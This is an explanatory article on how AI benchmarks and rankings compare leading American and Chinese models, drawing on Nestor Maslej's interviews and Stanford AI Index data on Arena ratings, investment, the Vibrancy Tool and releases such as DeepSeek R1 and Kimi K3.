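Models' scores have converged partly because of the tests. GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo were about one percentage point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers to each question instead of four. MMLU had made the two models look more alike than they were. MMLU-Pro now has the same problem, since the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91.2% in early 2026.

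Arena can't saturate in the same way, because there is no maximum rating. But if both models answer a visitor's question well, the vote may depend on tone or length. The 2026 edition also cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that companies can raise their models' ratings by training on data from the site. If several companies do this, the models could get similar ratings without being equally good at other work.

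In late 2026, the leading models were still close on broad measures. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, the closest Google had been to the top since February.

Models that score similarly on general tests are not necessarily interchangeable for every kind of work, because they can differ more on specialised tests. The open-weight gap, for example, is larger in cybersecurity.

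Models with similar scores may not be equally useful, either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the period when researchers designed it, so no one set of tests can fairly compare models from different years. They claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the attention it received, but that the open-weight models of mid-2026 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. If they are right, Maslej saw the gap close on benchmarks more than a year before it began to close in practice.

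A lead of a few months can still be valuable to a company whose customers want the newest abilities. To keep it, the company has to release a better model every few months, so it has a reason to go on spending even if each increase in compute brings less improvement.

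## Who does he think is ahead, the United States or China?

In 2025, Maslej thought the United States had the larger and better-funded AI sector, but China's best models were almost as good as America's. He did not predict which country would come out ahead.

In November 2024, Maslej and six colleagues released a new version of the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which put the United States far ahead of China. One of the six, Raymond Perrault, said "the gap is actually widening" in ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking*. Five months later, Maslej and the rest of the AI Index team reported that the best Chinese models had nearly caught up. Both findings can be true because the tool ranks a country's whole AI sector, while the later finding concerns only the best models.

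### How the Vibrancy Tool works

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, compare 36 countries on 42 indicators. They group these into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. To put papers, dollars and internet speeds on one scale, they give the highest country on each indicator 100 points and the lowest 0:

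indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's total is the weighted average of its pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median of their proposals unless a user changes the weights. With the default weights, the United States scored 70.06 for 2023, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

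The tool counts a country's notable models, but none of its 42 indicators measures how well they perform, so a Chinese model could outperform every American one and barely change the ranking. The ranking released in November 2024 used data from 2023, when American models still had a clear lead in performance as well.

Because each score depends on the leading country, China can improve and still lose points. Suppose the lowest country has almost no private investment in AI. China's $7.8 billion in 2023 would then score about 12 points, against 100 for America's $67.2 billion. In 2024 China's investment rose to $9.3 billion, but America's rose to $109.1 billion, so China would score about 9 points. Maslej similarly told Policy Prompt that Canada had slipped in the rankings mostly because other countries had sped up.

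The Free Press Journal's *India Ranks 3rd Globally In AI Competitiveness, Surpassing Major Economies* (2025) gives the United States 78.6 points and China 36.95. The gap had grown from about 30 points to about 42, but China's lower score does not mean its AI sector shrank.

Some of the indicators may also understate China's strength. The education pillar, for example, counts only degree programmes taught in English, although the team gave it a low weight because of its limited coverage. Where a country's figure is missing, the team fills in the median for all countries, which hides any unusual strength. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can reorder the countries in the middle of the table, but the American lead is too large to be overturned this way. Adjusting for population has a larger effect, putting Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States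 third.

Maslej commented cautiously on the ranking in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), saying that there were many narratives about which countries led in AI but little data to check them against. HAI's staff, rather than Maslej, wrote in the same announcement that the United States "is quickly pulling away".

### Models, papers and money

Maslej made his fullest comparison of the two countries in his 2025 interview with Gradient Flow. He said American institutions had produced 40 notable models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. China had more papers and patents overall, but the United States had far more of the 100 most-cited AI papers in each year from 2021 to 2023. He concluded that American research was better on average, though the difference was shrinking.

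The 100 most-cited papers are a tiny fraction of the total, so they show who does the most influential work but are poor evidence about the average paper. China has gained ground here too, with 33 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by then China also had a larger share of all AI citations, 20.6% to America's 12.6%. The United States still has the patents with the greatest impact.

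Since 2023, the two countries have moved closer together in the number of notable models and further apart in private investment:

| Year | Notable models, US and China | American models per Chinese model | Private AI investment, US and China | American dollars per Chinese dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 and 15 | 4.1 | $67.2 billion and $7.8 billion | 9 |
| 2024 | 40 and 15 | 2.7 | $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion | 12 |
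| 2025 | 59 and 35 | 1.7 | $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion | 23 |

The table seems to show that both countries released more notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but Stanford HAI says the number fell in every major region. Both can be right only if Epoch AI has since added more models from 2024. The 2025 figures have changed too. Rogelberg's article in April gave 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. That revision hardly changed the ratio between the countries, so the ratio is a better guide than the counts.

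Perrault cited investment when he said the gap was widening, and on that measure he has been right. But the figures leave out China's government guidance funds, so they probably understate its total spending. Much of the American money also goes to companies that aren't competing to build the best model, since investors funded 1,953 new AI companies in the United States in 2025. The 23-fold American lead in private investment therefore doesn't imply a comparably large lead in frontier models.

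Maslej told Gradient Flow that China was particularly strong in industrial robots and self-driving vehicles. The evidence is clearer for robots. According to Rogelberg, China installs more than 295,000 industrial robots a year and the United States installs 34,200. In driverless cars, China's Apollo Go completed 11 million rides in 2025, while the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 rides a week, a rate of 23 million a year.

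### Why DeepSeek did not surprise him

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The company trained it to reason by having it write groups of answers and comparing them under fixed rules, so the training did not need labelled examples or a second model to judge the answers. DeepSeek also reported using only a fraction of the usual hardware. Major American technology stocks then temporarily lost more than $1 trillion, as some investors feared that more efficient training would hurt those companies' business.

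Maslej spoke to Policy Prompt a few days after the market fell. He had read DeepSeek's paper the week before while preparing the next Index and thought the result was impressive, but "I didn't think it would lead to a massive stock market sell off". He saw it as continuing trends that were already visible. A newcomer, xAI, had already caught up with the established companies, and algorithms had been getting more efficient for some time.

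He thought investors were reacting to the threat that a Chinese start-up could match American laboratories with less hardware. Stanford HAI later wrote that R1 had raised doubts about US chip export controls. Maslej mentioned the controls as a broader question but gave no opinion on whether they had failed.

Later results support his reading. By March 2026, DeepSeek's best model had fallen to 79 points behind the leader on Arena. But three other Chinese developers, ByteDance, Z.ai and Alibaba, had models rated above DeepSeek's, so China's progress did not depend on one exceptional company.

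### Has the performance gap closed?

Stanford HAI says in the 2026 edition that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". But the Arena ratings show a slightly larger American lead than a year earlier. The last column gives the share of votes that each lead implies:

| Date and source | Best American model | Best Chinese model | American lead | Expected American share of votes |
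|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, in the 2025 edition | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 points | 53% |
| February 2025, in the 2026 edition | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 points | 51% |
| March 2026, in the 2026 edition | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 points | 56% |

The two editions give different figures for February 2025 because only the later one adjusts the ratings for style. The fairest comparison is within the 2026 edition, where the American lead grew from five points to 39. In the 2025 edition, only Google and OpenAI ranked above DeepSeek, the top Chinese company. By March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI all had models rated above the best from ByteDance, which had become China's top company.

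"Effectively closed" still reasonably describes how the gap has changed since May 2023, when GPT-4 was more than 300 points ahead of the best Chinese model and would have been expected to win at least 85% of votes. The phrase is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the gap was still shrinking in 2026.

Some of the press coverage exaggerated the recent change by comparing different tests. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% comes from Arena, and is the 39-point lead divided by the Chinese model's rating. The older figures come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and Stanford HAI dates them to the end of 2023:

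| Benchmark | What it tests | American lead, end of 2023 | American lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

Most of the narrowing on these tests had happened by the end of 2024. The press range also leaves out MMMU, where the lead was smaller at first but lasted longer. Part of the narrowing on the other three tests comes from saturation.

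On Arena, which cannot saturate in this way, the best American model's lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If the American model had about 1,250 points in January 2024, it was ahead by roughly 106 points and should have won 65% of votes.

Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, said at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence in 2025* that if this trend continued at the same pace, China would most likely have surpassed American performance by the following year. The lead had shrunk by about 83 points in 13 months, and at that rate the remaining 23 points would have disappeared in less than four more. But the trend did not continue. The lead changed hands several times, according to HAI, and the United States was ahead again in March 2026.

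Wald made that projection, and Maslej made no such forecast in either of his 2025 interviews. Another speaker at the event, the Council's technologist Sebastian Elbaum, came closer to what happened. He thought the gap might not get much smaller because it is harder to lead than to follow. A follower already knows that something is possible and often has some idea how others did it, but loses that advantage once it catches up.

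### Do companies abroad use Chinese models?

Maslej thought a high score would not be enough to win DeepSeek foreign customers. When a host of Policy Prompt asked about trust, he called it a big issue for him. DeepSeek's model did not give satisfactory answers about controversial events in the history of the Chinese Communist Party, and the host mentioned Tiananmen Square. Maslej said a model built to "different norms" might put off companies elsewhere.

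Open weights remove only some of these worries. A company that runs the model on its own computers does not have to send its data to China. But any censorship the model learned in training comes with the weights, and the company would have to retrain the model to remove it. That censorship matters more for a news service than for a firm that wants help with its code.

A few months later, Maslej told Gradient Flow that it was still unclear whether businesses outside China would build on Chinese open-weight models, even if these were better than the alternatives. He thought a competitive open-weight model from Meta or another American company could change that. But Meta fell behind, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes Chinese companies as the leaders in open-weight models.

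Elbaum said foreign adoption could matter even if Chinese models never took the lead, because a company that builds its products on another company's model comes to depend on it. A country whose models spread widely therefore gains customers and influence, which he regarded as a separate kind of dominance from having the best model. Maslej similarly thinks that use matters more than small differences in scores.

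The evidence on adoption since then is mostly indirect. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American labs were "clearly worried" about Chinese competition. He argued that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models. Mozilla supports open source, so he is not neutral, and companies can lobby against a threat before they lose any customers to it.

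Lower prices give foreign businesses a more concrete reason to switch to Chinese models. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI priced its Kimi K3 model well below the leading American models. Gordon (2026) reported that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI. If Maslej is right that many companies will accept a slightly weaker model to save money, some of them will probably choose Chinese models. Counting the foreign products that run on these models would be a much better test of this than looking at lobbying or prices.

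### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Investors reacted to Kimi K3 much as they had to DeepSeek, though less dramatically. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the release added to a sell-off in technology stocks, and that the Nasdaq fell 1.4% in a day. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July.

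Whether K3 had caught up depends on the test. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), it scored 57 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it came first on Arena's ranking for front-end code, which covers what users see on a website. It led Fable 5 there by 48 points, so it should win about 57% of votes between the two. That lead is larger than the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Arena's general ranking in March.

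Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, so readers have many to choose from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 shows that the answer depends on which benchmarks are used, and therefore estimates the current gap as a range. Raschka's 93-day estimate for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro also roughly indicates the gap between the countries, because the leading closed models are American.

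The United States has a clearer lead in computing power. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and reports that American models still use more training compute than Chinese ones. But American developers have not reported their figures, so Stanford HAI cannot fully confirm the difference in training compute for recent years.

Chips seem to constrain China more than electricity does. Chips from the American company Nvidia provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and American export controls limit China's access to them. The Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share. Rogelberg cites an analyst who had told *Fortune* that China's spare generating capacity had never fallen below 80%. Rogelberg also cites a suggestion by Goldman Sachs that the ageing American grid could hold back AI in the United States.

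Better methods can make up for some of the shortage. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of scaling as its predecessor, Kimi K2, because of two design changes. Bank of America analysts thought K3 showed that Chinese companies could make large gains despite limited computing power (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Maslej had likewise told Policy Prompt that a country needs more than a lot of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to lead in AI.

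But a more efficient method gives a lasting advantage only if competitors cannot copy it. Moonshot has described its design changes publicly, so American companies, which have many more chips, can try them too.
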